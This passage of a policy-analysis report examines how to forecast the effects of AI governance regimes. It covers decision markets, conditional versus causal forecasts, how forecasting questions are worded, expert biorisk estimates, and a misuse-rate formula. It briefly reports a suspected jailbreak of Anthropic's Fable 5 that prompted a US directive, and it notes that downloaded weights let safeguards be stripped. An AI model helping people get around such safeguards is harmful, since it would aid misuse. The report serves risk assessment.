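x P(y < c) + P(y ≥ c) E[f(x, y, z) | y ≥ c]

where E means the expected value. The outcome z does not affect the payout when y is below c, so a trader's beliefs about those cases cannot affect what they are willing to pay.

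In an invented example, two traders agree that there is a 50% chance that the bets will stand and that, if they do, the coin has an 80% chance of heads. If the bets are refunded, one trader puts the chance of heads at 40% and the other at 0%. Their overall estimates of heads are 60% and 40%, but they will pay the same price under any payout rule.

The proof assumes that a refund is possible and that the two traders agree about everything that could happen if the bets stand. An earlier version required them to agree only on the average outcome in those cases, but the blogger corrected it after a reader pointed out that a payout could depend on more than the average. The theorem also assumes that a trader predicts the closing price but does not influence it.

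This result shows only that one market's price can't always reveal what a trader believes about a policy overall. A regulator choosing between two policies could tolerate inaccurate prices if they still ranked the better policy first.

### What remains disputed

Some commenters defended the markets by arguing that traders can safely overpay for coin B only while they rely on someone else to learn the truth. If a trader's own bid puts B ahead, the operator may flip B because of that bid, and the trader then gets no refund for overpaying. Traders might therefore overprice unlikely options, but they would have no reason to push a worse option into first place.

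This argument works only at the end of trading, when no more information can arrive before the decision. Hanson discusses a version of the coin market in which the operator draws a random number from 1 to 30 every day. A 1 ends the market, a 2 reveals the truth about coin B, and any other number does nothing. The revelation has an even chance of coming before the market ends, so q is one half and the break-even formula gives coin B a price of about 74 cents. The price stays there until the operator draws a 1 or a 2, and if a 1 comes first, the operator flips the worse coin.

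Choosing a 59% coin over a 60% coin is a small loss, but the loss can be larger. In an invented variation where coin B has only a 45% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, the same reasoning would price it at about 62 cents, still above coin A.

Hanson accepts that prices in both versions of the game are badly biased and shouldn't be taken at face value. He points out that in both, traders set a price, new information arrives, and someone then makes a decision based on that information. He advises decision-makers to avoid this sequence by announcing the timing just before they decide and letting people with inside information trade. If the right moment is uncertain, they can run a market before each possible decision, with "wait" as an extra option. A bet on flipping coin B today would then stand only if the operator flipped it today, before any new information could arrive, and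 its price would be 59 cents.

He also thinks the problem is rare. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines a company's board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. The board knows exactly what the shares would be worth either way, while traders know only the range of possibilities. In his example, the conditional prices favour keeping the chief executive even though dismissal would be better for the company. He designed this as a worst case, and when he varies the relationship between the two share values, the prices usually favour the better choice. This is somewhat reassuring, but his variations are geometric examples rather than a sample of real decisions.

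The Manifold newsletter also calls the coin puzzle artificial, comparing it to gerrymandering, which can distort an election without showing that elections are useless. It adds that real decision-makers seldom know the exact odds or when the truth will come out. That is a fair point about a company dismissing an executive, but lawmaking is more vulnerable to the problem. A licensing bill can take many months to pass, and legislators will use new test results and incidents from that period to decide how to vote. Prices set when the bill is introduced would therefore predate information that legislators act on, which is the sequence Hanson warns against.

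Both sides agree that a price set well before a decision can mislead, but they disagree about whether the price at the moment of decision is reliable when the market determines the decision. Hanson argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect. Critics reply that each trader holds different evidence, so the market's choice can itself give traders new information. If traders expect the market to choose strict licensing only when many of them have seen alarming evidence, each will treat that choice as a bad sign and bid up the price of a contract on catastrophe under licensing.

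How much of this bias remains when the market closes depends on how fully prices reflect everyone's evidence by then. Experiments with coins cannot show how fully they would do so in markets on AI policy. Neither can the newsletter's other trial, in which Manifold's traders used a futarchy to choose their moves in rock-paper-scissors and beat a single opponent 4–3.

### Asking just before the decision

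Later forecasts are less biased because more of the common causes are already known. If forecasters can see that the world is in the warning state, their conditional forecasts become 10% with regulation and 20% without, and comparing them gives the correct effect of imposing regulation. Counting only harm after the decision also excludes futures in which a catastrophe led to regulation.

The drawback is that the advice comes late, after officials have written the bill and perhaps ruled out better options. Marginal Revolution's post shows why people want it sooner. It argues that a decision market could have shown how much a candidate named Platner was hurting the Democrats when the information would have been most useful, before his latest scandal. But the price would also have been least trustworthy then, because the party could still wait for news and drop him if it was bad.

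Some common causes also stay hidden until the decision reveals them. Dynomight imagines a billionaire who buys a company and may secretly hate its chief executive. If the executive is out within a month, traders will infer that the billionaire hates the executive and may ruin the company out of spite. The dismissal then looks harmful even if the executive was terrible.

For elections, Hanson has suggested letting bets stand only if the vote is almost tied. The result is then close to random, so we learn little about the state of the world from who wins. The same approach could work for a licensing bill that passes or fails by a vote or two. But such votes are rare, and a law that barely passed may get weaker enforcement than one with broad support.

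### Adjusting for common causes

Forecasters who know the common causes can estimate the risk separately for each combination of them and then average, as in the second formula above. Anders suggests doing this with a separate market for each possibility. In the warning-state example, this method requires four forecasts of harm and one of the warning.

The number of forecasts grows quickly with the number of common causes. Ten yes-or-no causes produce 1,024 combinations, so comparing three regimes would take 3,072 forecasts of harm. If the forecasts came from markets, operators would refund nearly all the bets, leaving traders little reason to take part. One of Anders's readers, who had worked on the mathematics, replied that the number need not grow so quickly if most of the factors do not affect one another directly, though he was unsure how to get the right quantities from a market.

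Dynomight warns that forecasters must adjust for everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, but for nothing that the decision changes. Suppose licensing reduces risk mainly by making developers delay their most dangerous models. A forecaster who compares only futures with the same number of dangerous models will miss most of the benefit and conclude that licensing does little.

### Randomising some decisions

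If a coin toss decides whether to regulate, the warning cannot influence the choice, and the conditional forecast equals the interventional one. But a government that always decided by coin toss would have no use for the forecast. Dynomight describes a compromise in which the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. Otherwise, traders get their money back and the decision-maker does whatever seems best, using the prices as a guide.

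*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) works out how much randomness honest forecasts require. In its example, a manager is choosing between two software developers and pays experts for improving the market's forecasts. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert thinks A's chance is really 70% and B's is right. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, nobody learns whether A would have finished on time, and the expert earns nothing. The expert does better by pretending that B is incompetent, so that the manager hires A and pays for the improved forecast.

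The manager can give every option some chance of selection and divide the expert's reward by that chance. If option a has probability d and the usual reward is s, the expert receives s/d when the manager picks a. The expected reward is d × s/d = s, so the expert gains nothing by steering the decision. A $10 reward becomes $20 for an option with a 50% chance and $1,000 for one with a 1% chance.

Chen and colleagues also prove that some randomness is unavoidable. If an option has no chance of being selected, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same payment for any report, so the payment cannot make both of them strictly prefer to report honestly. The coin theorem uses much the same reasoning. Reducing the randomness increases the manager's worst-case loss, which has no limit as the smallest probability approaches zero.

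The guarantee covers experts who care only about their expected payment, consider one prediction at a time and have no stake in the decision, but AI developers would have a very large stake. If bets stood only once in 200 times but officials read the prices every time, a company could bid up its preferred regime and rarely have to pay for it.

Hanson proposes a less disruptive form of randomness, in which officials randomly reject 5% of the changes they would otherwise have accepted. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to depend on the rejection being random. Judging by the warning-state numbers, they probably would. Randomly blocking 5% of regulation raises the forecast risk without regulation only from 2.9% to 3.1%, far below the true 5.6%, because the blocked cases are greatly outnumbered by futures in which governments never meant to regulate. But if traders bet only on futures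 in which officials were about to regulate, the forecasts are 7% when the regulation goes ahead and 14% when the random draw blocks it. These forecasts correctly show regulation halving the risk, but only for futures in which governments want to regulate.

Legislatures are unlikely to impose compute caps by lottery. An agency could more easily randomise details of a policy, such as which licensed developers to inspect first. That might show whether inspections reduce violations, but not how licensing compares with open release.

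Chen, Ruberry and Shnayder consider asking a single expert to recommend an option, which avoids forecasting every one. This can work if the expert's incentives match the decision-maker's. But the regulator then depends on one person's judgement and still doesn't know how much worse the rejected options would have been.

### Asking about an imposed policy

Researchers can ask experts for the interventional forecast directly, but they need to word the question carefully. As Anders told a reader, a sentence such as "If Hillary is elected, the U.S. will be nuked" can express either a conditional or a causal claim. Similarly, an expert asked about the risk "if Congress passes a licensing law" may picture the alarming events that would lead Congress to pass one.

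A clearer question would ask the expert to suppose that Congress passes the law on a stated date for reasons unconnected with any news about AI risk, and to keep their expectations about everything before that date unchanged. The survey could also ask for the chance of a warning state and for the risk with and without the law in each state. An analyst can then average the risks, weighted by the chance of each state, and compare the result with the expert's direct estimate. A large mismatch would suggest that the expert had answered the conditional question instead.

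The main drawback of asking forecasters what would happen if a law were imposed is that nobody can score their answers properly. Congress will either pass the law or not, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed, and if it does pass the law, its reasons for doing so may also be related to the risk being forecast. A prediction market can't settle bets on an imposed policy either, unless someone imposes the policy at random.

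Enforcement is part of a governance regime, so the forecasting question must specify it too. A licensing law imposed on a country where few people worry about AI might get a small budget and few inspectors, while the same law passed after a frightening incident might get plenty of both. If the question doesn't specify the level of enforcement, two experts who agree about everything else could give very different forecasts.

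## Asking experts and forecasters about each regime

A question about a governance regime should specify the rule, how it is enforced, when it takes effect, where it applies, how other people may respond, and what stays the same.

### Writing the regime into the question

Here is a licensing question that covers all six. Every detail in it is invented.

> On January 1, 2028, for reasons unrelated to any news about AI risk, the United States begins to require a federal licence before anyone releases a model trained with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations. An agency with 300 staff tests each model and refuses a licence if the model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons. Developers obtain a licence for 95% of the releases that need one. Foreign laws stay the same, but companies and criminals respond as you expect them to. What is the probability that, during 2029, someone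 deliberately uses an AI system to help cause an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people worldwide?

The second question would be what the same probability is without the licence. "No licensing" needs to be described in just as much detail, because the US government got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 without any licensing law. An expert who expects more of these informal requests will expect a licence to make less difference.

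The responses of companies and criminals are the hardest part of the question to word. Some criminals may switch to foreign models when US models become harder to misuse. This displacement is part of the law's effect on risk, so experts who were told to assume that nobody switches would overstate the law's benefit. The question therefore specifies the conditions before the law and leaves experts to predict its consequences. Foreign laws are an awkward case, since other governments may copy the US or try to attract its developers. Experts could predict that reaction too, but asking the question once with each reaction shows how much it matters.

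In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck offers a five-part template for such questions and illustrates it with a future OpenAI model. He wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a betting exchange.

| Part of the question | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives outside developers general access to GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
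| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | June 1, 2029 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 was necessary for the incident or contributed substantially to it |

The template makes the outcome clear enough to judge, but the condition describes one company's release, not a governance regime. It doesn't specify what other developers may publish or whether anyone enforces a rule. The forecast is also still conditional, so it can reflect OpenAI's reasons for omitting the extra safeguards. If OpenAI omitted them because its tests found GPT-7 harmless, the futures that meet the condition would be unusually safe.

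The last row can mislead a regulator who is comparing regimes. Suppose a licensing law keeps GPT-7 off the market and attackers use a foreign model instead. Deaths involving GPT-7 fall to zero, but total deaths may not change. It is better to ask for the total risk from all AI systems under each regime and subtract one from the other. This gives the marginal risk without requiring anyone to decide which model caused an attack.

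### A directive that did not count

Small differences in wording decided how forecasting questions treated an event in June 2026. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on June 9. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that three days later the company received a US export control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. The government believed that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, but Anthropic called the problem minor.

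Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the case as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's question to its expert panel covered only a system's initial public release, so the case did not count, even though it looks like the kind of event that a forecast of AI restrictions should cover.

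Other questions had different resolution criteria. Mantic, a site that lists forecasting questions, has several whose rules mention the directive or something like it.

| What the question is about | How it treats the June 12 directive |
|---|---|
| US, UK or EU restriction on the initial public release of an AI system | Does not count, because the models were already released |
| New federal law or final regulation on AI by the end of 2026 | Does not count, because the government used existing powers |
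| Government order restricting access to a model, before or after release | A similar order would count |
| OpenAI delaying or withdrawing a model | A similar suspension would count as a withdrawal |

Before the directive, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about new export controls that explicitly target the development of frontier models. A ban on using a finished model does not fit that wording well.

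These definitions affect risk forecasts too. Under the rules of another question on Mantic, a directive counts as soon as the government issues it, even if the government later withdraws it. That rule is sensible for forecasting whether officials will act, but it would be a poor condition for a question about catastrophe by 2030. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on June 30 and that Anthropic restored access the next day. A suspension of 19 days can hardly change the risk over several years, so a forecast conditional on such a restriction would be close to one with no condition. A question about a governance regime should state how long the rule stays in force.

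The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from US citizens, so it shut out everyone. An expert who knew the rule's text but not how the company would comply would have misjudged who lost access.

FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, predicted the length of the suspension reasonably well. On June 23, its median forecast was that Fable 5 would return on July 9, eight days later than it actually did. FutureSearch wrongly expected that foreign users would probably remain shut out for the rest of the year. The company graded this forecast itself, and the forecast covers only one event. In a separate forecast, FutureSearch gives a 12% chance that another developer will receive a comparable order by the end of 2026, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. These figures count only orders affecting models already in use, so they exclude cases where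 a government blocks a model before release.

### Epidemic risk with and without safeguards

The most detailed forecasts of how policies would change AI misuse concern biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants first gave an estimate without any added assumptions, then considered 13 scenarios for what large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, could do.

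The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening by companies that make DNA and RNA to order, it fell to 0.4%.

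According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, 78% of the experts had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute chose the generalists for their records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Their answers about the effect of AI capabilities were similar to the experts'.

The memo's key findings describe the safeguards as measures against jailbreaking, but a later passage adds that the law would also require frontier models to be proprietary, with closed weights. The experts were therefore judging better safeguards combined with a ban on publishing weights. This makes the study evidence about open release, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the safeguards.

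Influenza synthesis by non-experts adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline, and the safeguards and screening together remove 0.85 of them, or about 89%. This is approximate because it treats differences between medians as if they came from one person. But the 0.4% doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from the model rules, which an AI regulator with no power over DNA suppliers needs to know. If closed weights and jailbreak protection cut the added risk by two thirds, and screening then cut what remained by two thirds, the total reduction would be 89%. It would also be 89% if screening alone produced the whole reduction.

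The 1.25% is also not a forecast for open release. The scenario specifies what AI can do but not who may publish weights, so experts could average over open and closed futures. Suppose an expert gave equal weight to both and put the risk at 0.8% if the law banned open release. The risk with open release would then have to be 1.7% to give an average of 1.25%. (The equal weights and the 0.8% are invented.)

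The effect of a law requiring closed weights also depends on its timing. The law could prevent most of the harm if only companies have the models that help non-experts synthesise influenza, but it would come too late to recall those models if they were already available for download. Experts and forecasters therefore need a separate question for each case.

The design improves on a plain conditional forecast because the experts assumed a level of AI capability before comparing the risk with and without the safeguards. Governments might adopt safeguards because AI had become more capable, but that could not distort this comparison. Other factors that affect both the risk and the adoption of safeguards, such as a recent attack, still could.

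*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) provides a second set of estimates, from six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed its model of epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza and also helped plan attacks. This sixfold increase resembles the four- to fivefold increases in the larger study. However, Righetti also worked on that study and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run his survey, so the two are not fully independent. The reviewers were also very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.1% to 3.3% for the 0.6% estimate.

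### Experts who underestimated AI progress

Most participants in the larger study thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, on a test the researchers ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

This error undermines the 0.3% baseline. Under the averaging formula, an expert who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with virologist-level AI must put the chance of that capability arriving by early 2026, the date in the question, at no more than 20% (0.3/1.5). Once it has arrived, the expert has to raise the 0.3%, lower the 1.5%, or do some of both.

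*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later study by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the virology test. The respondents' median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this survey's slightly broader definition also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The earlier answers would have suggested a figure nearer 1.5%.

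Different people answered the two surveys, and some may not have known about o3's result. A test score may also seem more alarming as a hypothetical than after it has been achieved, when the world looks much the same as before. Whatever the reason, a forecast of how risk would change under some condition does not reliably predict what experts will believe once that condition is met.

Parry and colleagues count accidental releases, including laboratory leaks, as human-caused, so an unknown part of their 0.3% is not misuse. AI licensing might do little to prevent those accidents.

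### Policies that arrive together

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes an earlier two-day workshop with more direct questions about AI policy. The forecasting platform Metaculus organised it with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. About 20 experts and professional forecasters attended, and an average of five or six answered each question.

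Programs such as Auto-GPT, which had just appeared, placed a language model inside software that let it carry out a series of tasks. Some people worried that these systems would start to improve that software themselves. Participants gave this a 90% chance if governments did nothing to stop models from calling their own programming interfaces (APIs), and a 67% chance if governments restricted such calls. Aldred does not say by when the self-improvement would happen.

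Other answers from the workshop suggest that the 67% isn't the effect of one policy alone. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance of adoption by 2027. They gave a 5% chance to the combination of API restrictions and export controls, which would make it illegal for anyone in the US to open-source a model above a stated level. They put the chance of self-improvement at 60% if both policies were adopted.

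So in five out of every seven futures with API restrictions, export controls come too. Let x be the chance of self-improvement with API restrictions alone. Then

5/7 × 60% + 2/7 × x = 67%

which gives x ≈ 84%. On these figures, API restrictions alone reduce the chance only from 90% to about 84%, and most of the apparent benefit depends on limiting open release as well. The calculation is fragile because it combines medians from very small groups. Still, it shows why a question about one policy should also fix the others.

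Participants also gave US limits on training compute a 30% chance of adoption by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, compared with 10% otherwise. Adoption of a policy can therefore be strong evidence of danger. If a forecaster initially gave a moderate catastrophe a hypothetical 50% chance, learning that the US had adopted compute limits would triple the odds and raise the probability to 75%.

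"Moderate catastrophe" was defined broadly as any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that led at least one senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. There was no minimum number of deaths. Participants gave this an 80% chance by 2030, compared with 2% for a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity.

Compute restrictions also raised the forecast chance of having more than ten leading AI developers in 2030 from 51% to 68%, partly because the top companies could no longer pull ahead by using more computation. The group examining this side effect thought slower progress would probably outweigh the increased competition.

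The workshop is now mainly of historical interest. Its participants gave only a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027, which happened well before then. Aldred warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience". In a group of five, one person changing their mind can move the median a long way.

### Forecasts tested by a laboratory trial

Forecasts of biological attacks are particularly hard to check because there are almost no past cases to compare them with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the base rate of attempted, sophisticated modern biological attacks at effectively zero, whereas cybersecurity experts can consult decades of records on breaches and software flaws.

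A randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work provided a rare test of part of this reasoning. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents what share of novices would complete three core tasks, with and without access to LLMs.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
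| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Respondents as a group expected LLMs to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Superforecasters' predictions were closest to the result, followed by those of biosecurity experts and then virologists, who know the work best. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for preferring superforecasters to specialists.

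Experts in the 2025 study expected AI to take longer to pass a virology test than it did, while these respondents overestimated how much the AI of mid-2025 would help a novice in the lab. A regulator can't correct both errors by adjusting every expert forecast in the same direction. It may need to raise forecasts of what models can do and lower forecasts of what people achieve with them, at least until a trial with newer models shows otherwise.

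Three months later, 65 of the respondents saw the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a modest change given how far the results were from what most of them had expected, but novices are only one possible source of an outbreak.

Respondents also considered what they would think if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 and got different results. Their median outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices with LLMs succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. These points lie close to a straight line:

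annual risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × (success rate)

For example, a success rate of 25% gives an annual risk of 0.2% + 0.5% = 0.7%. On this reading, an annual risk of about 0.2% would remain even if no novice succeeded, from sources such as accidents and skilled attackers. Each ten-point rise in the success rate adds roughly 0.2 percentage points. Three medians are too few to establish a formula, but this one can be used to translate a policy's effect on novices into a change in risk. If closed weights held the success rate at 10% instead of 30% (invented figures), the annual risk would be about 0.4 percentage points lower.

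The 1.3% is also close to the 1.25% from the 2025 study, where half of non-experts could synthesise influenza. The tasks were different, but most respondents thought success in one would correlate with success in the other. This agreement suggests that experts have a fairly stable view of how novice skill affects risk, though no trial can test whether that view is right.

The respondents expected 7% of novices with LLMs to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If they have underestimated progress again, the risks at the upper end of the line will become relevant sooner.

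### Checking and combining the answers

The follow-up survey answers may be inconsistent. After learning the results, respondents gave a median overall risk of 0.2%, but the lowest of the three conditional risks was 0.3%. They expected a success rate slightly above 5%, so their overall risk should have been at least 0.3%. Each respondent may still have been consistent, because these figures are medians and some people left between surveys. A researcher with the individual answers can check this by asking each person for the probability of every condition, applying the averaging formula and sending back any inconsistent answers.

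Unstated assumptions about enforcement are harder to detect, because an expert's answers can be consistent with each other even if the expert assumed different enforcement from what the question intended. In an invented example, the risk is 1.2% without DNA screening and 0.4% if every supplier screens its orders. If 70% of suppliers comply and attackers choose a supplier at random, the risk is 0.7 × 0.4% + 0.3 × 1.2% = 0.64%. If attackers look for a supplier that doesn't comply, it could remain near 1.2%. Three experts could agree on all of this and still answer 0.4%, 0.64% and 1.2% because they assumed different compliance rates and different attacker behavior. Asking them to write down those assumptions would show why their answers differ.

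Structured methods can reduce overconfidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a protocol called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In the standard version, experts first study the question and answer it alone, then discuss their reasons as a group, and then revise their answers privately. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, and then their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Considering the extremes first makes it harder to settle on one number too early.

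Discussion usually brings answers closer together, but that doesn't make them more accurate. In the follow-up by Parry and colleagues, forecasts of outbreak risk varied much less. Respondents had seen the trial results, which is a good reason to converge, but they had also seen each other's forecasts, which may have encouraged some to conform.

Before that, a quarter of respondents put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a gap of at least 200 times. When forecasts differ this much, the method of combining them can matter as much as the policy. For example, five invented forecasts of 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5% have a median of 0.3% and an average of about 1.3%. Switching from the median to the average changes the result about as much as giving half of non-experts the ability to synthesise influenza did in the 2025 study.

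The median doesn't reflect how high the most worried expert's estimate is, while the average depends heavily on it. Neither is always the right summary, so researchers should choose their method before seeing the answers and publish the individual forecasts. Experts whose estimates of the risk differ 200-fold might still agree that a policy would halve it, so when comparing regimes, it also helps to work out how much each expert thinks the policy would change the risk and then combine those changes.

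Some researchers want to supplement human experts with language models that play the role of experts. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were interested in this but worried about how little evidence supports it. Models can give consistent and plausible estimates of cyber risk, but nobody has worked out how to calibrate those estimates against real outcomes. Comparing the estimates with those of human experts is also a weak test when groups of human experts disagree among themselves.

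### Using forecasts to trigger regulation

Abaluck proposes giving AI forecasts a legal role. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models with read-only access to every leading AI company's code, training runs and research notes. These models would estimate the risk of events such as a biological disaster over the next one, three, six and twelve months. If the estimated risk crossed a threshold, the company would have to pause development while human auditors investigated.

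Abaluck prefers rules based on forecasts to rules that apply once a model has shown a dangerous capability, since by then a company may already have made a dangerous system that its tests missed. Forecasts could prompt action earlier, and AI systems can update them far more often than a panel of experts can. But he finds that the best models only roughly match the median member of the public at forecasting and remain worse than superforecasters. He would therefore add human forecasts until the models catch up, and test the models against people before relying on them.

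Abaluck's models estimate the risk if development continues, so a pause prompted by a high forecast would not make that forecast wrong. Under the same design, officials would lift the pause once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

However, a catastrophe forecast can be checked against events only if it is low enough to let the company continue. Abaluck proposes testing the models on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. Good results would be encouraging, but a model could predict release dates well and still estimate the chance of a pandemic poorly.

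False alarms could be common. Abaluck suggests that the headline number might be the highest of several catastrophic risks. If a dashboard tracked five risks, and each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly crossing its threshold in any month (invented figures), the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Requiring a forecast to stay high for some time before it triggered a pause would reduce false alarms but slow the response.

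He leaves the threshold for separate analysis, but gives a 10% risk of extinction within a year as a clear case for immediate action. Because companies would have a strong incentive to hide bad news from the forecasting models, he proposes audits and penalties for deliberate concealment, including criminal liability.

Abaluck concedes that counterfactual forecasts, which estimate how the risk would change under different regulations, matter more for decisions than the forecasts he proposes. He leaves counterfactual forecasts out because they depend heavily on the details of each regulation. He thinks a high conditional risk can show that some action is necessary but not which action to take.

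That is a fair reason not to ask about "regulation" in general, but it is less persuasive when officials have a specific law in mind and can write its details into the question. It also applies to his own remedy, a pause. A high risk from continued development justifies a pause only if pausing would lower the risk. If one company stops and less careful competitors overtake it, the risk could stay the same or rise, so officials would also need a forecast of the risk under the pause.

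## Building a misuse rate from its parts

A regulator can also calculate the risk under a stated rule by estimating each part of that risk. For misuse, the parts are how many people seriously try to do harm, what share of them get useful help from AI, and how much that help improves their chances of success.

### The formula and a starting case

Let N be the number of serious attempts a year and a the share of them that get useful AI help. An attempt succeeds with probability s₀ without that help and s₁ with it. The N(1 − a) unaided attempts then produce N(1 − a)s₀ harmful events a year on average, and the Na aided attempts produce Nas₁. Adding these and rearranging gives

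annual rate = N[s₀ + a(s₁ − s₀)]

The first part, Ns₀, is the rate with no AI help at all. The rest, Na(s₁ − s₀), is the harm that AI adds.

Attackers can get help in two ways. Let q be the share who get it from a regulated model, meaning one whose developer has to follow the regime's rules. Regulated models refuse the remaining 1 − q, but a share r of those people find an equivalent elsewhere, perhaps a foreign model or one they can download. So

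a = q + (1 − q)r

The starting case uses N = 20, s₀ = 0.0005, s₁ = 0.0025, q = 0.30 and r = 0.10, all invented for illustration. Then a = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37, and the rate is 20 × (0.0005 + 0.37 × 0.002) = 0.0248 events a year, or about one every 40 years. With no AI help, the rate would be 0.010, or one every 100 years. AI therefore accounts for about 60% of the risk in this example.

Each policy acts mainly on one term. Licensing can lower q, because an agency can withhold permission from models that help attackers. Open release can raise r, because refused users can download a substitute. A compute cap is meant to lower s₁ by limiting how capable the best models become. None of these policies does much to s₀, which depends on factors such as laboratory skill, access to materials and police work. Governments can lower s₀ in other ways, such as DNA screening, which usually lowers s₁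 too because an attacker with a chatbot still needs to obtain the DNA.

The formula also shows how displacement weakens a policy. If r is 0.10, lowering q by ten percentage points lowers a by only nine, because a tenth of the newly refused attackers find help elsewhere. If r were 1, every refused attacker would find help elsewhere, and changing q would have no effect on a.

### How many people try

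N depends on what counts as a serious attempt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) counts one when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A forecaster who also counted people who gave up after an evening might get 2,000 attempts instead of 20 (both numbers are invented). The success chances would then have to be 100 times lower to give the same expected number of successes. It is therefore a mistake to combine N from one source with s₀ from another without checking that both define an attempt the same way.

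Righetti's estimate of attempted biological attacks starts with the people who might be able to carry one out. The table compares today with a future in which AI teaches laboratory skills and helps plan attacks.

| Group | Number of people | Could make a virus in a laboratory, today → with AI | Would try in a given year, today → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 per million |
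| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 per million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 per million |

Excluding those the authorities would stop, the number of people who could engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. Righetti's estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are much less likely to try. The ranges are very wide, and the 90% interval for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to about 13%.

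Even the number of capable people today is uncertain. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a sceptical review of the early evidence, cites estimates that only 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials. That is a third of Righetti's central figure but within the 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000.

The formula above holds N fixed, but in Righetti's model AI also makes people more likely to try. The simplest correction is to let M be the number of extra attempts a year that happen only because AI help is available. These attempts all get help, so they add Ms₁ to the rate. Five extra attempts (an invented number) would add 5 × 0.0025 = 0.0125 and raise the starting rate by about half, to 0.0373. A policy that makes help harder to get could reduce both the number of attempts and their chance of success.

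### What uplift trials have found

The starting case assumes that AI help makes an attacker five times as likely to succeed. The best evidence on this from a real laboratory is the trial whose results Parry and colleagues asked people to predict. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and had them work alone for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants received no instructions for the experiments and had to work out which materials they needed.

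The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Only four people succeeded with LLMs (5.2%) and only five without them (6.6%).

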